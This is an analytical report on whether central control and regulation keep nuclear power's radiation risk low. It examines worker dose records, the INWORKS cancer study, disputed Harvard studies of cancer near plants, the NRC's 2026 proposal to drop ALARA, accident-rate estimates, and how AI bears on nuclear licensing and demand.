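# Central control, regulation and safety in nuclear power and the AI used with it

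## What the claim says and how nuclear safety is regulated

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat of fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. About 36 countries have run them over the past seven decades, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an overview from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Fission leaves highly radioactive fragments in the fuel. Every country with reactors has a public body that oversees its reactors. In the United States that body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors and can order them to stop.

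Artificial intelligence (AI) has lately become part of the subject. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and engineers have begun to use AI in nuclear work itself. One view holds that nuclear power, and the AI tied to it, would carry very low radiation risk and meet high safety standards under central control and regulation. That view combines five claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

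1. In routine operation, plants give workers and neighbours very low doses of radiation.
2. Severe accidents are rare enough to accept.
3. Regulation is the reason for the low doses and the rare accidents.
4. Central control adds safety beyond what regulation achieves.
5. All of this remains true as AI spreads.

Doses can be measured, but what counts as "rare enough" depends partly on values, because a country has to decide how many evacuations it will accept in return for its electricity. The claim about regulation is causal, and an industry's low doses could result from its rules, from better equipment, or from owners not wanting to wreck an expensive plant. AI emits no radiation, so the promise of low radiation risk applies to it only through the plants that use it or supply it with power.

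### Four meanings of central control

Central control means that one body decides for the whole industry, but what it decides varies. It may own all the plants, as the Soviet state did, or run them, as the utility EDF runs every power reactor in France. It may write the safety rules for plants that many companies own and run, as the NRC does. A government may also command the regulator. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model of radiation risk behind its rules. Another order brought the agency's rulemaking under the review procedure that a president sets for the executive branch, as the NRC (2026) explained in a letter to an association of state radiation officials.

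A country can have some of these arrangements without the others. The United States has one national rule-maker and, since 2025, closer political direction of the regulator, but its plants have many owners. A safe record at a country's single operator would therefore not be a reason to let ministers overrule inspectors. Ordinary regulation already includes a national rule-maker, so evidence that regulation works supports central control only in that sense. It does not show whether a country should also merge its owners or operators.

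### How a reactor can harm people

A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, because its fuel contains too little of the uranium that fissions easily. The danger comes from the fission fragments, which are radioactive and keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat cannot be turned off. Just after shutdown it is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, so a large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces around 200. The decay heat falls quickly in the first hours and slowly afterwards, so the core needs cooling for a long time.

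If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel heats up. The metal tubes around it swell and split. The hot metal reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode. Eventually the fuel melts. Some fission products are gases, and others, including iodine and caesium, turn to vapour at temperatures a damaged core easily reaches.

How much radioactive material escapes in an accident depends on the structures around the core. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material in. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut off cooling about an hour after the reactors had shut down. Three cores largely melted within two or three days, the World Nuclear Association reports, and iodine and caesium escaped. The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, began with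 a runaway chain reaction rather than decay heat. A steam explosion destroyed the reactor, which had no proper containment, and a fire spread its contents. Designers therefore have to control the reaction, cool the fuel and keep radioactive material inside, and a plant can fail at any of these.

After a release, people receive radiation from the passing cloud and contaminated ground, and from what they breathe, eat and drink. The response to an accident can also harm them, and a claim about radiation risk alone leaves that harm out. McLean, Adlen and colleagues (2017), in *A restatement of the natural science evidence base*, a review of research on low doses of radiation, judged that evacuation, long displacement and fear caused substantial ill-health after Fukushima, but expected little or no discernible illness from the radiation.

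### Barriers, operators and regulators

The usual way to protect the public is to place several barriers between them and the fuel, which engineers call defence in depth. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when chemical engineers from DuPont built a plutonium reactor at Hanford in Washington State. The technology was unfamiliar, so they borrowed from chemical plants and put independent layers of protection around the radioactive source, as Blandford and May (2012) recount in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*.

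In a typical plant today, the fuel consists of ceramic pellets, which hold most of the fission products. The pellets are sealed in zirconium tubes inside a steel pressure vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick. A containment structure of reinforced concrete at least a metre thick surrounds the vessel. Staff can check each layer while the plant is in service. For example, radioactivity in the cooling water suggests a split fuel tube, and a loss of water suggests a leak in the pipes. Plants have more than one set of backup pumps and power supplies, preferably of more than one kind.

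Extra safety layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. If two backup systems each fail once in a hundred demands and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in ten thousand demands. But if one flood can disable both, the rate may be much closer to one in a hundred.

Nuclear safety depends on a division of responsibility as well as on machinery. The operator runs the reactor and is responsible for its safety. The regulator approves the design, checks that the operator keeps to the conditions, and acts when the operator breaks them.

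Regulation begins with licensing, in which an applicant submits a design and an analysis of how the plant would cope with hazards such as equipment failures, earthquakes and floods. The regulator's staff question the submission before anyone may build or operate the plant. In the United States, opponents can also contest an application at a hearing. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that NRC rules published in November 2026 usually give the most complex cases an 18-month schedule. How much new evidence an applicant must produce is also a policy choice. In October 2026 the NRC decided to let companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the agency's assurance that it will still review every proposal independently, though some commenters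 doubted this.

The licence then sets conditions for daily operation, such as how long a backup pump may be out of service before the reactor has to shut down. Inspectors visit the plant, read its records and watch its staff at work. If the operator breaks the rules, the regulator can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine or, at the most severe, order the operator to stop.

All this assumes an independent regulator, one that can decide on safety without direction from the industry or from officials who promote it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs and created the NRC. Blandford and May call a strong regulator, independent of the companies it licenses, "a necessary, though not sufficient, requirement for safety". They also want it insulated from political pressure as far as possible. Political command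 of the regulator reduces its independence by definition, but single ownership need not. A state that owns every plant can still keep its regulator separate from the ministry that runs them, though it may choose not to.

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and reviews national practice, but no world body can license a nuclear power plant or close one.

### Doses, limits and the yardstick of natural radiation

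The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, with one gray equal to one joule per kilogram. Five grays would warm a person by only about a thousandth of a degree. Yet a whole-body dose of 2.5 to 5 grays, received at once and without good medical care, kills about half of healthy adults within two months, according to a summary by McLean and colleagues. Radiation does this damage by breaking molecules, above all DNA.

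Different kinds of radiation do different amounts of harm for the same energy, and some organs are more sensitive than others. The sievert is a unit of dose that accounts for both. For gamma rays over the whole body, one sievert is about one gray. Routine doses are far smaller, so radiation specialists measure them in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert.

These numbers can be compared with natural background radiation, which everyone receives from rocks, space, food and especially radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that reviews the science of radiation, now puts the world average at about 3.0 mSv a year, according to *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), a notice from ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency. Many documents still use the older figure of 2.4 mSv. The estimate rose because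 the data improved, not because people receive more radiation. The Australian average is about 1.7 mSv. The NRC's *Dose (radiation)* estimates that Americans receive about 6.2 mSv a year from all sources, roughly half of it natural and nearly all the rest medical.

A dose limit is the most radiation that a worker or a member of the public may lawfully receive in a year from regulated activities, excluding natural background and medical care. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for the public. For workers, it recommends an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Most countries follow these recommendations. The United States allows workers 50 mSv every year, because the NRC chose not to adopt the lower figure when it last overhauled its rules in 1991.

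Behind the limits stands the linear no-threshold model (LNT). It is an assumption about cancer: the extra risk rises in direct proportion to the dose, and no dose is free of risk. As a formula,

extra risk = *k* × dose,

with the same *k* however small the dose. McLean and colleagues give a widely accepted illustration. If 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one of them would develop a cancer from it at some point in life, and about 42 would develop cancer from other causes. That makes *k* roughly 1 in 10,000 per millisievert. A year at the public limit would then add a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000, and five years at 20 mSv would add about 1 in 100 for a worker. Whether the line really runs straight down to zero is an open scientific question, and several other curves fit the low-dose data too. The NRC, in a rule it proposed in July 2026, reviewed the alternatives and found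 none with enough scientific support to replace the linear model.

If every bit of dose carries some risk, staying under the limit is not quite enough, so operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA. Suppose a repair would give a worker 8 mSv, and spending a day putting up shielding would cut that to 3 mSv. Both doses are within the limit, but ALARA requires the operator to put up the shielding if the cost is reasonable. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, describes limits and ALARA as two standards that have worked together for decades. The NRC's proposal would keep the limits and remove ALARA, and people disagree about whether doses would rise.

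Comparison with background is useful for scale, but it does not prove a dose harmless. Under LNT, natural radiation causes some cancers as well.

### Where AI enters

AI software in nuclear plants can search decades of maintenance records or look for early signs of a failing pump. The stakes depend on how its output is used, since a bad command to a control system could affect the reactor core, while a poor search result wastes an hour of an engineer's time.

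In licensing, applicants can use AI to draft documents, and the regulator's staff can use it to check them. Executive Order 14300 makes it US policy to use emerging technologies to speed up the modelling, testing and approval of new reactors. AI is attractive because it is fast, but a reviewer who relies on the same kind of software as the applicant may miss a mistake in a safety analysis.

Data centres' demand for electricity affects how many reactors a government wants and how soon, though it changes nothing inside a reactor. US policy is to expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and McDermott links the push to the boom in data centres and AI. In the proposed radiation rule, the NRC lists global competition in AI among its reasons for acting urgently. AI can therefore affect nuclear safety by changing the pace of a regulator's work, even if no plant installs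 it.

Governments may also want to regulate AI in its own right, and some people propose modelling the rules on nuclear oversight, with licences, inspectors and an international agency. The issue is whether institutions designed to oversee reactors, which are few, large and hard to hide, would suit software.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Dose records are the firmest evidence available. Many workers wear personal dosemeters, and the readings show directly whether doses are low, but not how the doses affected anyone's health.

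Cancer studies address that, but the effects of small doses are hard to distinguish from chance and other causes. If 10,000 people each received an extra 10 mSv, then on the figures above about 10 of them would develop cancer because of it, in addition to about 4,200 who would develop cancer anyway. Chance alone would move that 4,200 up or down by about 50. Among a million people, there would be 1,000 extra cases against a chance variation of about 500, but a slight difference in smoking between the exposed and unexposed groups could hide or mimic the effect. A study that finds no effect at such doses is therefore compatible both with no risk and with the risk that LNT predicts.

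Accident counts have the opposite problem, because accidents are unmistakable but rare. The World Nuclear Association lists three significant accidents at power plants in over 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). With so few, chance alone could change the estimated rate severalfold. Engineers also calculate accident probabilities from how often pumps and valves fail and people make mistakes. These calculations are good at finding a plant's weak points, but they can't cover hazards that nobody thought to include.

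The best evidence about the effects of central control would be a comparison between industries that differ only in who is in charge, but no such industries exist. Researchers instead compare plants with different owners and operators, but these plants also differ in age, design and how willing their operators are to report mishaps. Researchers can use organisation theory to suggest why an arrangement would go wrong in a particular way, but not to estimate how often it will.

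Accident investigations can reveal more about causes than statistics do, because investigators can read memos and question staff. But they don't cover plants that had the same bad habits and happened to avoid an accident, so a flaw that appears in every accident report may also be common at plants that have had none. Blandford and May note that such reviews tend to neglect what worked.

When a government directs its regulator, the orders and changed rules are visible within months, but a resulting rise in accident risk might not be visible for decades. A few years without an accident would prove little about whether the risk had risen. Tests of AI tools also give quick results, but on narrow tasks. A trial can establish how often a program misreads a maintenance record. Judging how those errors affect a plant's safety also requires knowing who relies on the program's answers and whether anyone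 would catch a mistake.

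## What dose records and cancer studies show

Nuclear workers are closest to the radiation and wear dosemeters, so their records are the best guide to routine doses. In the United States, most workers who are closely monitored receive no measurable dose in a year. Those who do average about 1 mSv, or 2 percent of the legal limit, according to Tilson and Stein in *Two New Papers Are Wrong About Cancer Risk from Nuclear Plants*. Both write for the Breakthrough Institute in defence of nuclear power, but French records suggest a similar figure.

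*Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (Laurent, Samson and colleagues, 2022) covers 80,348 workers, with dose readings going back to 1950. The average worker was monitored for about 20 years and accumulated 15.7 mSv, a little under 0.8 mSv a year. Natural radiation gives the average person worldwide about 60 mSv over the same period. The workers' totals varied widely. A third had a recorded total of zero, half had 1.3 mSv or less, and one had 668.6 mSv. International guidance now allows a worker to average at most 20 mSv a year, and it would take 33 years at that rate to accumulate 668.6 mSv.

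Doses also seem to have fallen over the decades. Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024), in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, studied French, British and American workers together. Those hired before 1958 accumulated an average of 30.3 milligrays (mGy), or roughly 30 mSv, while those hired later accumulated 13.9 mGy. This is partly because many of the later recruits were still in mid-career when the records stopped. But follow-up averaged 33 years for the later group and 40 for the earlier one, and that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in doses.

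In the same data, the average dose is lower for France (12.9 mGy) than for the United States (16.8) or Britain (20.2). These averages don't show that central control lowered French doses. The French follow-up starts in 1968, while the American one starts in 1944, when methods were cruder. The American workers came from weapons and research sites and a naval shipyard, and governments owned most of the British and American sites too.

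People who live near plants don't wear dosemeters, so specialists calculate their dose from operators' measurements of what the plant releases into air and water. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, put the typical release at "very small fractions of a single millisievert per year" in a webinar reported by the American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2026). He estimated the corresponding risk, if there is any, at between one in a million and one in 100 million. Tilson and Stein describe routine emissions as hundreds to thousands of times lower than natural background, which would be roughly 0.001 to 0.03 mSv a year. The two estimates agree, though both come from supporters of the technology.

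| Dose | mSv per year |
|---|---|
| US limit for a worker | 50 |
| Internationally recommended limit for a worker, averaged over five years | 20 |
| Natural background, world average | 3.0 |
| Limit for a member of the public | 1 |
| US worker with a measurable dose, average | about 1 |
| French worker, average over years of monitoring | about 0.8 |
| Person living near a plant | about 0.001 to 0.03 |

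### What happened to 310,000 workers

The International Nuclear Workers' Study (INWORKS), which the World Health Organization's cancer agency coordinates, is the main attempt to find out whether doses like these cause cancer. It covers 309,932 people who did radiation work for at least a year in France, Britain or the United States and whose employers monitored their exposure. Researchers corrected the old dosemeter readings for changes in equipment, calculated the dose to each organ, and looked up which workers had died and what they died of. Follow-up ended in 2012 in Britain, 2014 in France and 2016 in the United States. By the end of follow-up, 103,553 of the workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, meaning cancers other than those of the blood and lymph systems.

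The comparison is between workers with higher and lower doses. A comparison with the general population would mislead, because people fit enough to get and keep a job tend to live longer than average. Laurent and colleagues found this "healthy worker effect" strongly in France, and it could easily hide a small harm from radiation. The INWORKS researchers therefore compared people of the same country, sex, age group and decade of birth, and also allowed for social class and length of employment. They left out the most recent ten years of each person's dose, since a solid cancer takes time to develop and kill. The statistical model is

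death rate = baseline rate × (1 + *β* × dose),

where *β* is the excess relative rate, the proportional increase in the death rate per gray. For solid cancers, Daniels and colleagues give *β* as 0.52 per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. Zero lies well outside that interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

For a worker with a total dose of 20 mGy, slightly above the average of 17.7, the solid cancer death rate rises by 0.52 × 0.02, or about 1 percent, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Solid cancers caused about 27 percent of the deaths in the study. If 270 of 1,000 unexposed workers would die of solid cancer, roughly three more would die of it if all 1,000 had received 20 mGy. The rule of thumb that 100 mSv gives one person in 100 a cancer would predict two extra cases, so the two methods roughly agree. Applied to the whole study, the coefficient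 implies that radiation caused a few hundred of the 28,089 solid cancer deaths. Leukaemia responds more strongly, with an excess of 2.68 per gray, but it is so much rarer that 20 mGy adds less than one leukaemia death per 1,000 workers.

Smoking is the most obvious alternative explanation for the association, because the analysis did not adjust for it directly. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, lung cancer would produce a false link with radiation. When the researchers excluded lung cancer, the coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.46. This makes smoking unlikely to be the main cause, but it could still contribute because it causes other cancers too. The analysis also left out doses from radioactive material inside the body. The coefficient was higher among people hired from 1958 onwards than in the full group, which is evidence against attributing the result to the heavy exposures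 and poor records of the early years.

The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki received their doses in an instant, while workers received theirs over decades. Comparing the two groups helps address the open question of whether slow exposure does less harm because the body has time to repair the damage. Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, cite an excess for solid cancers of 0.37 per gray among male survivors of working age, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.60 that overlaps heavily with the INWORKS result. For leukaemia, the survivors' figure is 2.63, almost the same as the workers'. Neither comparison suggests that slow exposure is much less harmful, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for some difference.

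Tilson and Stein quote the view that large studies of workers have found "no definite link" to cancer at low doses. They rely mainly on the Million Person Study, an American project that has produced almost 80 papers. The INWORKS results make that view hard to maintain as a general statement. The French cohort alone gave a positive but statistically insignificant association for solid cancers, which Laurent and colleagues describe as consistent with the other worker studies. Although France has one of the largest nuclear industries in the world, its cohort had too few deaths to establish whether there was a link. INWORKS also leaves the risk at the smallest doses uncertain. About 96 percent of its workers received less than 100 mGy, but the few who received more have a large influence on the slope of the fitted line, and a straight line through everyone's data does not prove that the risk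 per unit of dose is the same at 2 mGy as at 200.

### The claim that people die of cancer near plants

If an average career in the industry raises a worker's rate of solid cancer death by about 1 percent, the effect on people living near a plant should be far too small to detect. Two recent Harvard studies nevertheless report large effects. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 115,586 cancer deaths in the United States between 2000 and 2018 were attributable to living near a plant, with an interval of 56,964 to 173,326.

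The researchers scored each county by its proximity to nuclear plants. For every plant within 200 km of the county's centre, they divided 1 by the distance in kilometres, then added the results. A county 50 km from one plant scores 0.02, as does a county 100 km from each of two plants. They averaged each plant's contribution over ten years and compared the scores with cancer death rates in people over 35, by age group and sex. The model adjusted for income, education, race, smoking, body weight, population density and several other county characteristics. Higher scores were associated with higher cancer death rates in nearly every group. The largest relative risks, close to plants, were about 1.2, meaning a death rate 20 percent higher.

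*Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA* (Alwadi, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used new cancer cases instead of deaths and ZIP codes instead of counties. It attributed 20,618 cases over the same years to seven plants in or near the state. The relative risks were much larger. At 2 km from a plant, the model's estimates were 2.53 for women aged 75 and over and 1.97 for men aged 55 to 64. The risks fell steeply with distance and were negligible beyond about 25 km.

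Neither study measured radiation. The researchers acknowledge this and other limits. They had no data on individuals, so they could not tell whether the people who died had been exposed to anything, or how long they had lived in the area. They treated all plants alike, regardless of what each one released, and did not look at childhood cancers. The formula that converts a relative risk into a number of deaths assumes that proximity causes the cancers, but the researchers write in the county paper that its findings "cannot establish causality". The figure of 115,586 is therefore an estimate of how many deaths proximity would have caused if the whole association were causal, rather than a count of deaths known to have been caused by it.

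In Nuclear News' *Nuclear power plant proximity study sparks controversy* (2026), Petros Koutrakis, one of the researchers, defended the use of distance. He argued that exposure is self-evidently higher closer to a source and that other environmental studies use distance in the same way. That is reasonable for a factory whose smoke is the main local source of a pollutant. Near a nuclear plant, however, the extra dose is tiny, and natural radiation varies from place to place by much more. The extra dose could be ten times higher closer to the plant and still be too small to matter.

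Several outside specialists made this objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of cancer mortality*. Jim Smith, an environmental scientist at the University of Portsmouth, pointed out that doses from inhaled material drop off within a few kilometres, so they cannot explain differences between counties tens of kilometres away. Richard Wakeford, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of Manchester, added that in a county-level study the few people who live within 10 km of a plant are far outnumbered by the rest of the county. He recalled an earlier study of US counties in which radon, a known cause of lung cancer, appeared to protect against it because the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking.

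Smoking could also skew the results here, but in the other direction. The county study adjusted for current smoking rates, but many of today's lung cancers come from cigarettes that people smoked decades ago. The 115,586 deaths are only about 1.6 percent of the 7.4 million cancer deaths in the study, so a small difference between counties that remained after adjustment could produce them. Utilities also built many of the plants near north-eastern cities, which differ from thinly populated counties in ways that averages cannot fully capture. Changing the 200 km radius or the ten-year average made little difference to the results, but those checks used the same plants and cities. The Massachusetts paper notes that a place's score changes only when a plant opens or closes, so the studies mostly compare different places rather than the same place before and after such a change.

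The types of cancer might help to separate radiation from other causes. Wakeford and Amy Berrington, a cancer epidemiologist at London's Institute of Cancer Research, criticised the county paper for combining them. The Massachusetts study had separated them, and found associations with cancers of the lung, breast, prostate, thyroid, bladder, kidney and several other organs, and with melanoma, for which sunlight is the main known cause. CND Salisbury, an anti-nuclear group, reposted figures from a further May 2026 paper in *Reactors + Cancer* (2026). They attribute about 78,000 deaths from lung, breast and colon cancer to proximity, with lung cancer the largest share. An excess across so many cancers, with lung cancer the largest, doesn't rule out radiation, but it doesn't point to it either, because it is what one would expect if people near plants had smoked more or had their cancers diagnosed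 more often.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Tilson and Stein object that neither study has a control group, because every area counts as exposed to some degree. But a study can compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones without an unexposed group, just as INWORKS compares higher doses with lower ones. Tilson and Stein also suggest that the Massachusetts result merely reflects an ageing population, but the paper analysed rates within age groups. Berrington noted that radiation is usually more dangerous to people exposed when young, whereas the county associations were strongest in later life. This objection is not decisive, because the study grouped people by age at death, not age at exposure. In INWORKS, nearly all of the solid cancer risk was associated with doses received after age 35, although the difference from earlier doses could be due to chance.

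### Testing the size of the effect

Berrington's other objection, that the risk is much too large for the doses, can be checked with the INWORKS coefficient. A relative risk of 1.2 is an excess of 0.2. At 0.52 per gray, that requires

0.2 / 0.52 ≈ 0.385 gray,

or about 385 mSv. Someone who received the full public limit of 1 mSv from a plant every year would need 385 years to reach it. At 0.01 mSv a year, a more typical dose for a neighbour, it would take 38,500 years.

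Explaining the total number of deaths by radiation also requires strangely high doses. For radiation to raise cancer deaths by 1.6 percent across all the counties in the study, the average resident would need to receive about 30 mSv from the plants, more than the average INWORKS worker accumulated in a career. The largest relative risk in Massachusetts, 2.53, would require nearly 3 gray, which is often fatal when received all at once.

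Applying a worker coefficient to the public calls for caution. The workers were adults, 87 percent of them men, and healthy enough to be employed. The public includes children, pregnant women and people who are already ill, some of whom are more sensitive to radiation. Workers' recorded doses came mostly from gamma rays outside the body, whereas people living near a plant may also breathe or swallow radioactive material, which can concentrate in particular organs. INWORKS counted deaths, while the Massachusetts study counted diagnoses, which include cancers that people survive. The coefficient is also uncertain, but even at the top of its interval, it would take 260 mSv to produce a relative risk of 1.2.

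These reasons might justify a coefficient several times higher for some people. But to get a 20 percent increase from 0.01 mSv a year over 40 years, the coefficient would have to be almost 1,000 times higher. Australians receive about 1.3 mSv a year less natural radiation than the world average. With such a coefficient, a difference of that size over 40 years would multiply cancer death rates more than twentyfold, which does not happen. It is much more likely that the association has some other cause than that the plants near these counties released far more than anyone recorded, for decades and across the whole country.

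Some findings about people near plants are still useful. The county paper cites a German study in which children under five living within 5 km of a plant had 2.2 times the leukaemia risk of children farther away. Smith cites a British study of childhood cancer that found no association with distance. The recorded doses seem too small to explain the German result, which has no accepted explanation. INWORKS cannot settle the question because it includes no children, and a full assessment of the public risk would need better evidence on them.

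### The dispute over ALARA

Routine doses are low, but people still disagree about how hard operators should try to reduce them further. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed keeping the legal dose limits but dropping ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below those limits where reasonable.

The industry objects to ALARA's uncertainty and cost, and has long argued that complying with it is expensive and time-consuming, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Suppose that shielding which cuts a worker's dose from 8 mSv to 3 mSv costs $10,000. At one extra cancer per 10,000 mSv, it prevents 0.0005 of a cancer, which works out at $20 million per cancer prevented. A company and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether that is too much, because ALARA sets no figure for what is "reasonably" achievable.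 The NRC now accepts much of the industry's complaint. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC argues that nobody could tell how far below the limits was far enough, that enforcement became subjective, and that some of the spending brought no meaningful gain in safety.

The argument for keeping ALARA starts from LNT, because if there is no safe threshold, every reduction in dose has some benefit. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that the NRC was right to reaffirm the model, but that dropping ALARA would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

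The executive order that led to the proposal described ALARA as resting on LNT and told the NRC to reconsider both. The NRC kept LNT. An earlier review, which ran from 2015 to 2021, had also supported the model, and little new evidence had appeared since, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). So the NRC rejected the scientific argument against ALARA but dropped ALARA anyway, for administrative reasons. These decisions are consistent, because a regulator can believe that small doses carry small risks and still decide that, below some level, reducing those risks is not worth the paperwork. That is a judgement about costs and values, which better radiation biology alone would not settle.

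The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach". Duties such as monitoring and training would apply once a worker's expected dose passed a set percentage of the limit, and stricter measures would apply as it neared the limit. Operators would also get a new procedure for planned doses above the normal limit. Existing licensees could keep their present programmes. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing plants. He sees the main benefit in new reactors, because designers would know in advance how much shielding to include.

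The proposal also covers radioactive material that plants release into air and water. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes this part as an increase in the dose limits for such releases, but NRC staff dispute this kind of reading. The figure in question is 25 millirem (0.25 mSv) a year. David Garmon of the NRC called it a threshold for reporting releases to the agency and said that operators would still have to record and monitor them "down to zero", according to ASNT (2026), a society for people who test materials with methods such as radiography. The limit for the public would remain 1 mSv. A neighbour who received 0.25 mSv in a year would take on a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 40,000 from it, which is small but 25 times the risk from 0.01 mSv.

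The proposal is not yet law. The agency refused requests to extend the comment period, which closed on 31 August 2026. McDermott reported that in July the agency expected to finish the rule within months. Other rules under the same order became final in October and November, but no final radiation rule had appeared by late November.

### Limits, ALARA or something else

The limits alone can't explain why doses are so low. US law would allow a worker to receive 50 mSv every year for 30 years, a total of 1,500 mSv. Based on the INWORKS coefficient, that total would raise the rate of solid cancer death by 78 percent. At the actual average of about 1 mSv a year, the increase after 30 years would be about 1.6 percent.

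ALARA is an obvious possible reason for the low average dose, but operators have other reasons to reduce doses. Radiation slows maintenance because workers have to wear protective clothing, take turns and leave early. Every hour a reactor is idle costs money, so owners save by keeping the cooling water clean and using robots where possible. Companies also have to consider lawsuits and recruitment, and a safety margin helps prevent workers from accidentally exceeding the limit. Part of the low average reflects jobs that involve very little radiation.

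No study has separated these causes. ALARA has applied in the United States for about 50 years and has spread around the world, so there is no comparable modern industry without it. The lower doses of workers hired after 1958 do little to isolate the rule's effect, because that group includes people who started before the rule and long after it. Dose records therefore show that the regulated industry keeps routine exposure low, but not how much regulation contributes to that.

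The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's own habits to keep exposure down without ALARA. This may be right at existing plants, which already have the shielding and staff trained to use it. It is less certain for new reactors, where a designer's decision to save money on shielding would affect dose rates for decades. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, so its sites could give an early indication of whether exposure rises without it. If 100,000 workers each received 1 mSv a year more than now, LNT would predict about ten extra cancers for each year of exposure. The increase would appear in dose records within a year or two, but the cancers would take decades to appear and would be too few to detect.

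## What accident counts and risk calculations show

Dose records describe plants that are working normally. The overall radiation risk of nuclear power also depends on how often a reactor has a severe accident and how many people the accident harms. The simplest estimate uses the three accidents that the World Nuclear Association counts in about 20,000 reactor-years:

3 / 20,000 = 0.00015,

or 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors running, that means one accident somewhere in the world every 15 years.

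Three is a small number to base a rate on. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *n* accidents when *λ* are expected is

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*n* / *n*!

If the expected number of accidents were 0.62, three or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur equally rarely. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. For 440 reactors, that is between one accident every 5 years and one every 73 years.

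The answer also depends on what counts as an accident. Three cores melted at Fukushima, and counting each one raises the total to five. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, prefers this method because each reactor's operating time is also counted separately. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count Fukushima once because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns and the Poisson formula assumes independent events. Counting cores makes sense for checking a calculation about a single reactor, but the number of separate accidents matters more to people deciding whether to accept nuclear power.

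The counts differ more over smaller melts. Rose and Sweeting include one at a British power reactor near Dumfries in 1967. Raju leaves that one out but adds two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, gives a total of 11. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only the five large melts. It notes that about 50 kg of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel at Saint-Laurent melted in 1969, and that the fuel at Greifswald overheated without melting.

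If Chernobyl is left out because its design had weaknesses that modern reactors lack, the operating time of similar reactors should be left out too. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives a regional breakdown that allows a rough version of this calculation. Its four regions had three accidents in 14,900 reactor-years, or 2.0 per 10,000. Without Eastern Europe, there were two accidents in 12,600 reactor-years, or 1.6 per 10,000, so the rate hardly changes.

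| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Per 10,000 reactor-years | With 440 reactors, one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three significant accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 | 15 years |
| The same, without Eastern Europe | 2 | 12,600 | 1.6 | 14 years |
| Each Fukushima core separately | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 9 years |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 2.7 | 8 years |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 | 4 years |
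| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 | 3 years |

The newest designs have had no severe accidents, but they also have little operating experience. After *N* reactor-years without an accident, the data are compatible with rates up to about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95 percent of the time. A design with 500 accident-free reactor-years could therefore have a true rate of 60 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is 40 times the world average. Regulators can't wait for enough operating experience to measure the rate, so they ask for risk calculations.

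### How engineers calculate the risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the accident rate of a particular plant from how often its equipment fails and its staff make errors. Engineers list initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which traces what could happen next and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree ends with either the fuel safe or the core damaged.

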